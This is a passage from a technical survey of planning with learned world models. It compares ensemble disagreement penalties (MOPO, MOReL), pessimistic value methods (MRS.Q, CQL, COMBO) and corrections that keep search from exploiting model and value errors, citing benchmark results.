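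A wrong σ can defeat the penalty. If the ensemble's σ in some region is one-fifth of the true error scale, a multiplier of 4.9 covers slightly less than one true standard deviation, and about one plan in six there has an error larger than the penalty. Ten independent candidates from that region would include at least one such plan more than 80% of the time. If σ were accurate, a planner would need more than 10^130 fixed candidates before it required a multiplier five times larger, so a fivefold mistake in σ matters far more than any realistic increase in search.

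Error scales are most likely to be wrong in the places a search tends to reach. Kim and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties depend on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are bad, but generative models can be confident far from their data. They prefer to measure how well the data cover an action, which limits a planner without relying on the model's confidence. Errors may also have much heavier tails than a normal distribution. In the invented example, the exploiting plans are rare and badly wrong, the penalty does not detect them, and a modest multiple of the reported σ would not cover their errors.

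*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the plans a planner searches determine which parts of the learned dynamics matter most. Held-out recordings contain ordinary behaviour, so good calibration on them is not enough. A better test, which adds almost no work to the sweep, is to count how often the chosen plan's true cost exceeds its predicted cost plus the penalty at each budget. If the bound holds for every plan in the search, that share should stay below δ as the budget grows. If the share climbs, the penalty is failing on the plans that the search selects, even if the success rate hasn't fallen yet.

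## Penalizing disagreement between models

The uncertainty term u in ĉ(a) + λu(a) usually comes from an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. The planner runs each candidate plan through every model and adds a penalty based on the spread of their predictions. Ideally, the models agree where the recorded data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. The penalty can catch an error only when the models disagree, so its usefulness depends on how often they disagree when they are wrong about the plans that a long search selects.

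### How the spread enters the cost

The members of an ensemble usually share an architecture and a dataset. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) describes the common recipe, in which members start from different random weights and are trained on the same examples in a different order. A bootstrap ensemble also gives each member its own random resample of the data. Training pulls all the members towards the same predictions near the training data, but it doesn't correct their initial differences further away, so their predictions there tend to diverge.

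Dropout is a cheaper substitute. It switches off a random subset of one network's units on each run, so repeated runs give different predictions. Zhang and colleagues use it to get K predictions of a plan's final latent state, z₁ to z_K, with mean z̄. For a goal g, their planner computes

P = ‖z̄ − g‖² and U = (1/K) Σ ‖z_k − z̄‖²,

and minimises P + λU. Suppose plan A has P = 4 and U = 3, while plan B has P = 5 and U = 0.5. Without a penalty, the planner picks A. Once λ is above 0.4, it picks B.

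When the cost is a squared distance, the average of the K members' costs is exactly P + U. A planner that averages these costs already penalizes disagreement with a weight of 1, but a planner that scores the average prediction doesn't penalize it.

Averaging alone can raise reward substantially. Lutter and colleagues planned with CEM and averaged the ensemble members' predicted rewards. With deterministic models, an ensemble doubled the reward on a task where the agent catches a ball in a cup and raised it by up to 20% on other tasks.

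### MOPO's lower bound

The theory behind these penalties comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm uses the learned model to train a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) instead of running a new search at every decision. The algorithm maximises the return, a sum of rewards in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. The number of policy updates corresponds to the search budget.

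Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replace the reward r(s,a) with r(s,a) − λu(s,a) and prove when this makes the model's return a lower bound on the true one. Let V(s) be the policy's true expected return from state s. The damage from one wrong prediction is

G(s,a) = E[V(s′) under the model] − E[V(s′) in reality],

which is how much better the predicted next state is than the real one. Replacing real steps with model steps one at a time shows that the model overestimates the policy's return by γ times the discounted sum of G, taken over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This is convenient because the algorithm can generate those visits without touching the real environment.

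V is unknown, but it can't exceed r_max/(1 − γ) in size if no reward exceeds r_max. G is therefore at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions, which measures how much probability the model puts in the wrong place. If u is at least as large as this distance for every state and action, a condition like the one *WOMBET* assumes, then with λ = γ·r_max/(1 − γ) the penalised return in the model is no higher than the true return for any policy.

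The bound holds however hard the algorithm searches, and Yu and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the search runs to convergence. The theorem guarantees that the resulting policy's true return is at least that of any other policy, minus twice that other policy's total penalty. In particular, the resulting policy should be about as good as the policy that collected the data, because the model is accurate in the situations that policy encounters.

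The drawback is a very heavy penalty. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the maximum possible.

The practical version of MOPO lacks the guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the exact bound needs the policy's true value function, which nobody has. Yu and colleagues instead train several models that each predict a mean and a standard deviation, and set u to the largest predicted standard deviation in the ensemble. Strictly, this doesn't measure disagreement, since all the models could predict the same mean and the same large standard deviation. The user picks λ, which should be larger if u understates the true error and smaller if u overstates it.

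Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets from D4RL, a benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. MOPO scored higher than the same algorithm without the penalty on eleven of them. Its average score was 36.7, compared with 23.5 without the penalty, on a scale where 100 is expert level. The difference was largest on a task that required behaviour outside the data. A four-legged robot trained on recordings of running straight ahead had to run at an angle, and its average return was 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it. All of these scores come from the end of training, so they don't measure the effect of more or fewer updates.

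### MOReL's cut-off at unknown states

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead of a sliding penalty. It labels a state-action pair "known" if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α in total variation, and "unknown" otherwise. Any unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state called HALT, where it collects a large negative reward forever.

They prove that a policy's return in this modified model exceeds its true return by at most 2γR_max·α/(1 − γ)², plus a term for errors in the starting state. This bound also holds for every policy, but it's loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so the largest possible overestimate is 200. An α of 0.01 allows an overestimate of 198. To keep the overestimate below 10, α must be no more than about 0.0005.

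In practice, MOReL trains four models and treats a state-action pair as unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. A planner could use the same rule by discarding any plan with a step over the threshold. This would be stricter than a penalty, which Yu and colleagues argue for because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

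*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts at uncertain states, but gives zero reward from then on instead of a large negative one. If a planner minimises cost, ending a plan at no further cost would reward it for reaching an uncertain state, so a cut-off has to cost more than any ordinary failure.

Kidambi and colleagues also plot true return against the amount of optimization, with and without the cut-off, which is rare in this literature. On three simulated walking and hopping robots, performance without the cut-off could degrade quickly after a few hundred policy updates, while with it the return rose almost steadily and stayed high after many updates. The return in the modified model also never substantially exceeded the true return during training, as expected from a valid bound. This is decent evidence that the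 cut-off did more than slightly delay the decline, though the curves would look the same if the decline were delayed until after training ended. The evidence also comes from policy training, where each update changes the policy a little, so it may not apply to CEM.

### Measures, ensemble size and rollout length

MOPO and MOReL use different measures of uncertainty, and neither paper compared the two. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared these and several other measures in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They checked how well each measure ranked predictions by their true error. One test used recordings from policies that the models hadn't seen. Another used trajectories from policies that had learned to exploit the model, which they replayed in the simulator to get the true next states.

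| Measure | HalfCheetah, unseen recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, unseen recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two predictions (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entries are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The ensemble standard deviation combines the spread between the members' means with the noise that each member predicts. It had the highest correlations throughout, but the differences between measures are small compared with the drop in correlation on HalfCheetah from unseen recordings to policies that exploit the model. Two measures that compare the members' full probability distributions had almost no correlation with the error on HalfCheetah.

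The measures also track error better than they track novelty. The ensemble standard deviation picked out the largest tenth of errors with an AUROC of 0.90, and the tenth of points furthest from the data with an AUROC of 0.79. The models in an ensemble can therefore agree far from their data, and their predictions there are sometimes correct. This makes a disagreement penalty less restrictive than a limit on distance from the data, but also riskier.

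**Ensemble size.** MOPO and MOReL both measure uncertainty with a maximum over the ensemble, which can rise but never fall as models are added. Their penalty weight or threshold therefore has to be reset whenever the ensemble changes size. The standard deviation changes much less with ensemble size. Lu, Ball and colleagues found no size that was best in general, and an automatic tuner chose ensembles of 6 to 13 models, depending on the dataset.

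**Rollout length and weight.** Yu and colleagues tried only 1 and 5 for both the rollout length and the penalty weight λ. The tuner chose lengths from 5 to 47 steps and weights from 0.21 to 39. The tuned settings averaged 65.2 on D4RL, against 34.2 for MOPO in the same code. Lu, Ball and colleagues think the long rollouts work because model errors come in spikes and don't simply build up, so a longer rollout is fine if the penalty catches the spikes. For a planner, this suggests raising the weight along with the horizon. But the tuner changed all the settings at once, including the uncertainty measure, so we can't tell from the results how much the weight contributed.

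The effectiveness of an ensemble penalty also depends on the search method. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients*, show that ensemble spread can have local minima away from the data, especially when there are few members. A gradient planner can get stuck in one of these minima. On a task where a cart swings up a pole, CEM was slower than gradient search on the same kind of ensemble objective but found better plans. Suh and colleagues attribute this to CEM's random sampling, which can move it out of a local minimum.

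### Tests inside planners

Zhang and colleagues ran the most precise test of the penalty weight, λ, in a planner. Their sweep used one LeWM model per task, four dropout predictions per plan, 30 rounds of CEM and replanning. Each cell shows the change in success, in percentage points, from the same planner at λ = 0, over 100 seeds of 50 episodes each.

| Task | Success at λ = 0 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
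| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher | 78.1% | −0.5 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +3.3 |
| PushT | 86.2% | +1.4 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −4.5 |
| Cube | 67.6% | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| TwoRoom | 84.5% | −1.4 | −2.1 | −4.7 | −13.4 |

If the two sets of 5,000 episodes were independent, the 95% interval on Reacher would be roughly ±1.6 points. Reusing the same starts and goals should narrow that interval, but several of the smaller gains could still be noise. The gain on Reacher also shrank as the sample grew. With 20 seeds, it was 4.4 points at both λ = 20 and λ = 50.

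Rewarding disagreement between models with a weight of 3 lowered success on PushT by 16 points, while penalizing it with the same weight raised success by 1.4 points. The large drop shows that disagreement does carry information about which plans are bad. The penalty may help so little because an ordinary search already avoids most plans with high disagreement.

It's also hard to predict when a penalty will help. Zhang and colleagues tested λ = 10 on nine checkpoints from one Reacher training run, with 50 episodes per cell. The effect was +6.8 points at epoch 3, −2.8 at epoch 8 and +5.6 at epoch 25. On TwoRoom, one-step prediction error fell by a factor of about 500 over training, but the penalty's effect fluctuated around zero. They then used prediction error to forecast a gain at a new Reacher checkpoint. The average gain was 3.2 points, but only two of five seeds improved, so the forecast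 failed the criterion they had set in advance.

The mixed results with a region missing from the training data (+20 and −4 points) suggested that goals in unfamiliar territory are difficult to handle with a penalty. The penalty can steer the agent away from false shortcuts through the region, but it also discourages the agent from entering the region to reach the goal.

Two tests on Wall found much larger gains. One of them, Zhang and colleagues' five-prediction setting, seems to test averaging, because they report no weight for the spread and discuss the setting as averaging several imagined futures.

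Tian and colleagues retrained four more DINO-WM predictors, added the released one, and penalized disagreement among the five. Success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.61. They tested the ensemble only at the released budget of 300 candidates and 30 rounds, and did not include it in their tests with 900 candidates or with 60 rounds. They also don't report results for the five predictors without the penalty, so averaging could account for some or all of the gain. The fair comparison is with the unprotected planner at its best budget, which reached 0.56. Compared with that planner, the ensemble solved about 7 more of the 148 problems.

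Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, separate the effect of averaging checkpoints from the effect of penalizing their disagreement. They scored each candidate plan with three checkpoints and rescaled each checkpoint's costs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the candidates. A candidate's final cost was the average of its three rescaled costs plus β times their standard deviation. To isolate the choice of plan from the search, they had the checkpoints choose among 128 candidates whose true outcomes they had already obtained in the simulator. With averaging alone (β = 0), the three checkpoints together chose better than a single checkpoint in 16 of 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe. This fell to 12 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 2.

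With replanning on PushT, the order reversed. A single checkpoint succeeded in 89.6% of episodes, averaging three reached 90.8%, and adding the penalty raised that to 92.0%. A single checkpoint with 900 candidates per round instead of 300, which uses the same computation as three checkpoints, reached 89.3%. The penalty might matter more with replanning because the planner's choices affect which candidates and states it encounters later, but the evidence is from one task, and the penalty improved on averaging alone by only 1.2 points.

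| Test | Predictions per plan | Search budget | Single prediction | Averaging only | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher, Zhang and colleagues | 4 dropout runs | 30 rounds | not in this test | 78.1% | 81.5% at the best weight |
| Wall, Zhang and colleagues | 5 dropout runs | 30 rounds | 35.6% | 50.8% | not reported |
| Wall, Tian and colleagues | 5 predictors | 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39% | not reported | 61% |
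| PushT, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues | 3 checkpoints | 300 candidates per round | 89.6% | 90.8% | 92.0% |

These tests show that ensembles can raise success at the usual search budget, sometimes by a lot. None of them varied the budget with the penalty switched on, so we can't tell from them whether a disagreement penalty flattens the curve for a CEM planner or delays it.

### Errors that the models share

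Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, because they share the data's gaps and mistakes, and often an encoder. If the encoder discards a detail of the scene, no predictor built on it can recover that detail.

Wall is a clear case of errors with a shared cause. Tian and colleagues traced the exploiting plans to faulty labels in the released data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learns both, so it underestimates by half how far an action moves the position, and the planner exploits this by choosing actions that are too large. Validation loss looked normal throughout because the validation data had the same fault. More predictors trained on these labels would tend to learn the same error. Fine-tuning on corrected labels raised success to 0.82, so the disagreement penalty recovered about half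 of the available improvement, and shared error is a plausible reason it didn't recover more.

Lutter and colleagues saw a more dramatic failure with a simulated humanoid. The planner chose actions that the models predicted would make the body float in mid-air, and neither type of ensemble they tried prevented this. The planner only averaged the predicted rewards, so a disagreement penalty might have prevented some of these plans. But the plans had a high average reward, which suggests that many of the ensemble members made similar mistakes.

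Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues measured how much error checkpoints share. For each pair, they correlated the two checkpoints' errors in the rescaled costs of the truly best 13 of 128 candidates, then subtracted the correlation from one to get the independent share. This was between 0% and 28% for checkpoints that differed only in training seed. Those checkpoints all started from the same released model and trained for just 1,500 more updates, so models trained from scratch may well share less error.

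In a simple model, each ensemble member's error has standard deviation σ, and a fraction s of its variance is independent of the other members' errors. The spread between members then reflects only the independent part, which has standard deviation √s·σ. Averaging M members leaves an error with standard deviation σ√(1 − s + s/M).

| Independent share s | Spread the ensemble shows | Error after averaging 3 members | Error after averaging any number |
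| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.10σ | 0.997σ | at least 0.995σ |
| 9% | 0.30σ | 0.97σ | at least 0.95σ |
| 20% | 0.45σ | 0.93σ | at least 0.89σ |
| 32% | 0.57σ | 0.89σ | at least 0.82σ |

At a share of 9%, the average for same-recipe checkpoints on Wall, the spread understates the error by a factor of more than three. A larger λ would fix this if the share were the same for every plan, but the share almost certainly varies, and a long search tends to favour plans where it is smallest. Adding members doesn't help with those plans, because it only gives a more precise estimate of a spread that is too small.

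More varied ensemble members seem to help. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues replaced three seeds of one recipe with one checkpoint from each of three recipes, which differed in their training data and loss. The independent share rose in all six combinations of model and task, for example from 0.09 to 0.32 on Wall and from 0.20 to 0.29 on PushT with LeWM. The benefit of averaging over a single checkpoint also rose in all six, by a median of 2.2 points of the gap between the model's choice and the choice it would make given the true outcomes. No single combination was statistically significant, but the consistent direction of the results is encouraging.

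### Choosing the members and the weight

Making the ensemble members more varied is probably a better use of computation than adding more of them. If 20% of the error variance is independent between members, going from 3 members to 10 only lowers the error after averaging from 0.93σ to 0.91σ. Three to five models that differ in training data, loss or encoder are a sensible start. Checkpoints with different encoders produce latent states that can't be compared directly, but the planner can still compare their rescaled costs, as Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues do. Dropout runs need the least computation but are also the least varied, since every run uses the same trained weights. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on Reacher between two, four and eight dropout runs (80%, 80% and 82% success, on one seed), while doubling the dropout rate lowered success from 80% to 64%.

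Before tuning the weight λ, a developer should check that the spread is related to the model's error on the planner's own plans. This takes perhaps 50 candidates per problem, drawn from the last round of a long search and run in the simulator. The correlation between different members' errors shows how much of their error is shared. The rank correlation between the spread and the amount by which the model underestimated the cost shows whether the spread can identify plans the model wrongly favors. If this rank correlation is near zero, changing λ is unlikely to help, and the members need to change.

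The penalty weight λ also needs a sensible scale. Tian and colleagues set it to β·σ(ĉ)/σ(u) in each round, where σ(ĉ) and σ(u) are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the uncertainty across that round's candidates. A given β then has a similar influence on the ranking in every round and on every task. If the penalty is instead scaled to the size of the costs, it can overwhelm the differences between candidates, which were about 90 times smaller than the predicted values in Zhang and colleagues' tests with TD-MPC2.

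No default weight is safe, because the best value varies widely between tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, it was 50 on Reacher, 10 on Cube, 3 on PushT and 0 on TwoRoom. A grid such as β = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, run at several budgets, is a reasonable start. One can also estimate a value from the same executed plans by dividing each plan's true cost minus its predicted cost by its u, then taking the 95th percentile of these ratios. With that value as λ, the penalised cost is at least as high as the true cost for 95% of those plans.

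The most useful warning sign is a 95th percentile that keeps rising with the search budget, because a fixed weight will then probably only delay the decline. The same problem can also appear when the spread of the models' predictions for the chosen plans falls while the gap between those plans' true and predicted costs widens. Raising λ in response can worsen the problem, because it pushes the search harder towards plans on which the models agree.

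When the penalty weight λ is too large, the agent hesitates, stays near its starting point or runs out of time, and the failures are worst for goals in areas with little recorded data. The chosen plans also have a high predicted cost, which means the model predicts that they will fall short. If the agent does just as well with λ = 0 and the same ensemble, the penalty is unnecessary.

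## Using pessimistic value estimates in the search

Disagreement penalties account for errors in the world model's predictions. Many planners also depend on a learned estimate of how well the agent will do after the plan ends. A search can exploit errors in that estimate even when the world model is perfect, and the usual countermeasure is to make the estimate deliberately low. Most work on this comes from reinforcement learning, so in this section higher scores are better.

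### A learned value at the end of a short plan

In principle, a planner could score every plan to the end of the task, but long plans are hard to search. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it to a dead end. Only the last state gives a reward. The planner has a perfect model and the true value of every state, and it samples action sequences at random. With A actions, a horizon of n steps and m samples, the chance that at least one sample stays on the chain is 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ. For ten actions and 1,000 samples, this is 63% at three steps and one in ten million at ten steps. Pessimism wouldn't help because the scoring is already perfect, but looking one step ahead with the value function would solve the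 problem.

Planners such as TD-MPC2 therefore look only three steps ahead and use a learned value for everything after that. The score of a plan is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃)),

where the r's are predicted rewards, γ is the discount factor, s₃ is the predicted final state and π is a policy network that trains alongside the planner. Q is the value function, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking an action and then following the policy. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward, the Q term makes up 97% of the score, so the planner is mostly ranking plans by a learned guess about their final states.

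The agent learns Q from recorded steps. For a step that earned reward r and led to state s′, the training target is r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). The planner chose the recorded actions, but the policy network π chooses the action in the target, because searching for every target would be too slow (each update would need 256 searches at the default settings). When the two choose differently, the target depends on the value of an action that rarely appears in the data, so there are few observations to correct that value. Training also pushes the policy network towards actions with high Q, including those whose Q is too high, and the error spreads from one target to the next. When the agent acts, the planner again selects for high Q by choosing the highest-scoring of thousands of plans.

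### Adding search to an agent that did well without it

Chang and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but normally takes actions directly from its policy network. On 17 simulated control tasks, they added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 tasks but lowered MR.Q's on 16.

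Model accuracy doesn't explain the difference. MR.Q predicted the value of plans more accurately than TD-MPC2 on 11 of the 17 tasks. On humanoid-stand, MR.Q's average error was 4, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2, yet search lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. But these errors are averages over situations the trained agents encountered, so they may understate the errors on plans that a search considers.

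Chang and colleagues also measured overestimation directly. They took 50 states from each trained agent's behaviour, ran the agent onwards from each state 100 times in the simulator, and compared the average return with the learned value. Adding search to MR.Q made its values too high on nearly every task. Search helped MR.Q only on Ant, which was also the task with the least overestimation. TD-MPC2's values were less inflated overall, but they were much too high on the five tasks where it did better without search. This is only a correlation across tasks, so reducing the overestimation and seeing whether search starts to help gives better evidence.

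### Taking the minimum of several value functions

Chang and colleagues' own agent, MRS.Q, is MR.Q with search and ten value functions instead of two.

1. **Set a low target.** For each recorded step, all ten functions estimate Q(s′, π(s′)), and the training target uses the lowest estimate.
2. **Train.** All ten functions train towards this target.
3. **Score plans the same way.** The model rolls each candidate plan forward three steps, and the planner adds the lowest of the ten final values to the predicted rewards.

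A small example with three value functions shows how this can change which plan wins. Suppose two plans have these predicted rewards and final values, with γ³ = 0.97:

| Plan | Predicted rewards | Three estimates of the final value | Score with the first estimate | Score with the mean | Score with the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 40, 31, 22 | 40.8 | 32.1 | 23.3 |
| B | 2.5 | 29, 28, 27 | 30.6 | 29.7 | 28.7 |

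The search picks plan A when it uses a single value function or the mean, but plan B when it uses the minimum. Plan B is the right choice if A's final state is really worth 25, but a serious mistake if that state is worth 40.

Taking the minimum of the value estimates acts like a disagreement penalty whose weight increases with the number of value functions. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16, the lowest of ten 1.54 and the lowest of twenty 1.87.

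Whether this flattens the overoptimization curve depends on how much error the value functions share. Suppose many plans are equally good, and each value function's errors are independent across plans and normal with standard deviation σ. The table shows roughly how much the chosen plan's value is overestimated. MRS.Q scores about 3,000 plans per decision.

| Scoring | 3,000 plans | 3,000,000 plans |
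| --- | --- | --- |
| One value function | 3.5σ | 5.1σ |
| Minimum of ten, with independent errors | 0.2σ | 0.8σ |
| Minimum of ten, with 20% of the error variance independent | 2.6σ | 4.0σ |

The minimum overestimates a plan's value only if all ten value functions do, which is rare when their errors are independent. When the errors are mostly shared, taking the minimum lowers the overestimate by about 1σ, but the overestimate still grows about nine-tenths as fast as with one value function. The second case is probably more realistic, since all ten functions learn from the same data and targets.

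Chang and colleagues tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks from three families, with one set of hyperparameters and ten seeds per task. Gym scores are relative to an older agent, and the other scores are returns divided by 1,000.

| Benchmark | MR.Q, no search | MR.Q with search | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
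| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Among the eight agents compared, MRS.Q had the highest average on every benchmark except the Control Suite. Three of the others were versions of TD-MPC2 that keep the policy network close to the search's actions. But MRS.Q's advantage over MR.Q, which doesn't use search, is clear only on HumanoidBench. Their confidence intervals overlap on Gym, and MR.Q did slightly better on the Control Suite. Training also takes longer with search, at 53 hours per run for MRS.Q and 10 for MR.Q.

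The ablations support overestimation as the cause. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and by 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, which is most of MRS.Q's score there. With five, it fell by 0.37 and 0.13, and with twenty it barely changed. When training still used the minimum but the search scored plans by the mean, the score fell by 0.33 and 0.19, so pessimism in the search itself seems to matter. The Control Suite was much less sensitive to these changes, which Chang and colleagues suggest is because its rewards are smoother and its episodes don't end early.

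Every run used the same search budget (six rounds of 512 plans, with a horizon of three), so the ablations can't show whether pessimism flattens the overoptimization curve or delays it to larger budgets. Unlike planners with frozen models, the agents also kept collecting data, which can correct an inflated value once the agent has acted on it.

Evers (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, tested a softer version, in which the planner subtracts β times the disagreement among eight estimates of a plan's return, made with four dynamics models and two value functions. The agent applied the penalty only when re-planning from stored states to train its policy network. A moderate β clearly helped a humanoid with hands walk and had mixed effects on a two-joint arm, while larger values worsened performance on a dog-running task. Also using the penalty to choose real actions brought no further gain on four HumanoidBench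 tasks, which is somewhat at odds with the MRS.Q ablation. In the baseline agent, which had no penalty, Evers also cut the plans per round in the training searches from 512 to 64 with little loss.

### Conservative Q-learning and COMBO

An ensemble minimum works only if the value functions disagree. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. It trains a policy on a fixed dataset by repeating these steps:

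1. **Sample** recorded states, actions and rewards.
2. **Push down** the values of the actions that currently look best in those states. The most common version lowers log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth stand-in for the largest value.
3. **Push up** the values of the actions in the data.
4. **Fit** Q to the usual target, r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).
5. **Improve the policy** using the new Q.

Steps 2 to 4 happen together, by minimising

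α(E[log Σ exp Q(s,a)] − E[Q(s, recorded action)]) + ½E[(Q − target)²],

where α sets the strength of the pessimism.

The effect is easiest to see in a variant that lowers the values of the current policy's actions. If Q can fit every value exactly, one update lowers the value of an action by α(p/q − 1), where p is how often the policy takes the action and q is how often the data contains it. Suppose the policy takes each of two actions half the time, and they make up 5% and 95% of the data. The rare action's value falls by 9α and the common one's rises by 0.47α, so the policy's average value falls by about 4.3α.

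Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, pushing down alone makes Q a lower bound on the true value of every action in the recorded states. Adding the upward push makes the estimates less pessimistic, but then the lower bound holds only for the policy's average value, and the values of actions common in the dataset can be too high. A bound on the average is enough for training a policy, but it protects a planner less, because a planner looks for the highest value it can find and can reach states outside the dataset.

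*COMBO* (2021) extends the method to states that a world model generates. The algorithm first trains the model on the dataset and rolls out the current policy in it. It then lowers Q on the state-action pairs from these rollouts, raises Q on the recorded pairs, and fits Q to targets from a mixture of both. Finally, it improves the policy against this Q and starts again with new rollouts. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), COMBO's main advantage over MOPO and MOReL is that it doesn't need an uncertainty estimate, which can be wrong. COMBO also has a guarantee of safe improvement over the policy that collected the data, and its values are provably less pessimistic than CQL's.

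COMBO looks like a better fit for a planner than CQL because it lowers values in imagined states, where a planner uses them. But its rollouts follow the policy, and a long search can reach states that the policy would never visit. The strength of the pessimism also needs tuning, and *COMBO* offers no way to choose one setting for all datasets without trying policies in the real environment.

### Deeper search in Atari games

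In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) varied the search budget while using a pessimistic correction. They added a tree search to Rainbow agents that had already learned to play Atari games. The budget was the search depth d. With A possible actions, the search compared all Aᵈ sequences of d actions. It used the exact game simulator, so its only source of error was the value the agent assigned to the final states.

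Plain search often scored below the original agent, sometimes as low as random play, and the largest drop came at depth 1. In one Breakout position, the ball was falling and the agent correctly preferred to move left. After one step of search, left had the lowest value of any move. The agent had rarely made the other moves in training, so it overestimated the values of the states they led to. The search and the original agent agreed on only 18% of moves in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite.

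The correction comes from a simple model of this bias. Final states that follow the agent's own preferred first move have value errors with standard deviation σₒ, and those that follow any other first move have a larger standard deviation σₑ. The maximum over the noisier group is inflated more, by about

B = √(2 ln A)·(σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2.

The planner subtracts γᵈB from the best score of each first move other than the agent's own. It estimates the two standard deviations from how much each move's value changes after one step of search.

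This penalty grows slowly as the search gets larger. With 18 actions, σₑ = 2 and σₒ = 1, B is 3.9 at depth 2 and 5.0 at depth 4, while the number of sequences rises from 324 to about 105,000.

With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth in all the games, often more than doubling by depth 4 and reaching about five times as high on BeamRider. The corrected search beat plain search at every depth except on Asteroids, where the two did equally well. This is encouraging but limited evidence of a flatter curve. A deeper search also replaces more of the estimated value with exact rewards, which would help even without a correction. Hallak and colleagues also tuned a constant that multiplied the correction, and they reported no searches deeper than depth 4. A learned model would add its own errors at every step.

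New agents trained with the search running throughout learned their values on the states the search visits, and they needed no correction. After two days of training, depth 4 beat depth 1 on all five reported games, with the Asteroids score rising from 2,093 to 17,929. This supports the explanation that the value function fails because the search reaches states it wasn't trained on.

### Value errors that remain when the model is perfect

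If value errors are the main problem, a penalty on model uncertainty may work for a reason other than the intended one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the true simulator. Performance collapsed, although the theory predicts that it should improve with a perfect model, where penalties such as MOPO's become zero. The average score of MOBILE, the strongest penalty-based method they tested, fell from 96.7 with the learned model to 38.5 with the true one over nine D4RL datasets. On one Hopper dataset, its score fell from 112.6 to 6.1.

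This happens because these methods train on short rollouts of k steps from recorded states. Some states, called "edge-of-reach" states, are exactly k steps away, so they appear only at the end of a rollout. The algorithm uses their values as targets but never updates them, because no action is taken from those states in training. If their values are too high, the policy learns to move towards them, the error spreads to other states, and values can grow without limit. In a simple two-dimensional environment, correcting the values of just 0.4% of the sampled states fixed the problem completely.

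Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties have mostly been fixing this problem by accident, because models are also less certain far from the data. Their method, RAVL, drops the model penalty and takes the minimum over an ensemble of value functions. It averages 93.8 on the same nine datasets with the learned model and 96.0 with the true one. The result therefore supports using value pessimism rather than relying on model uncertainty.

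This result applies to methods that cut rollouts short and use a learned value function to estimate the remaining return. A planner that scores plans only by their distance to a goal image has no value function that could overestimate returns. The models learned from D4RL data are also very accurate, and Sims and colleagues note that model errors could matter more elsewhere. For a three-step planner like TD-MPC2, a better world model could shrink the disagreement penalty without reducing the value errors.

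### Long rollouts in place of pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) argues more directly against pessimism. In its example, an agent chooses between two slot machines over 100 pulls. The data contains only the first machine, which pays out half the time. Ensemble disagreement is about ten times higher for the second machine, so a large enough penalty makes the agent play the first one on every pull.

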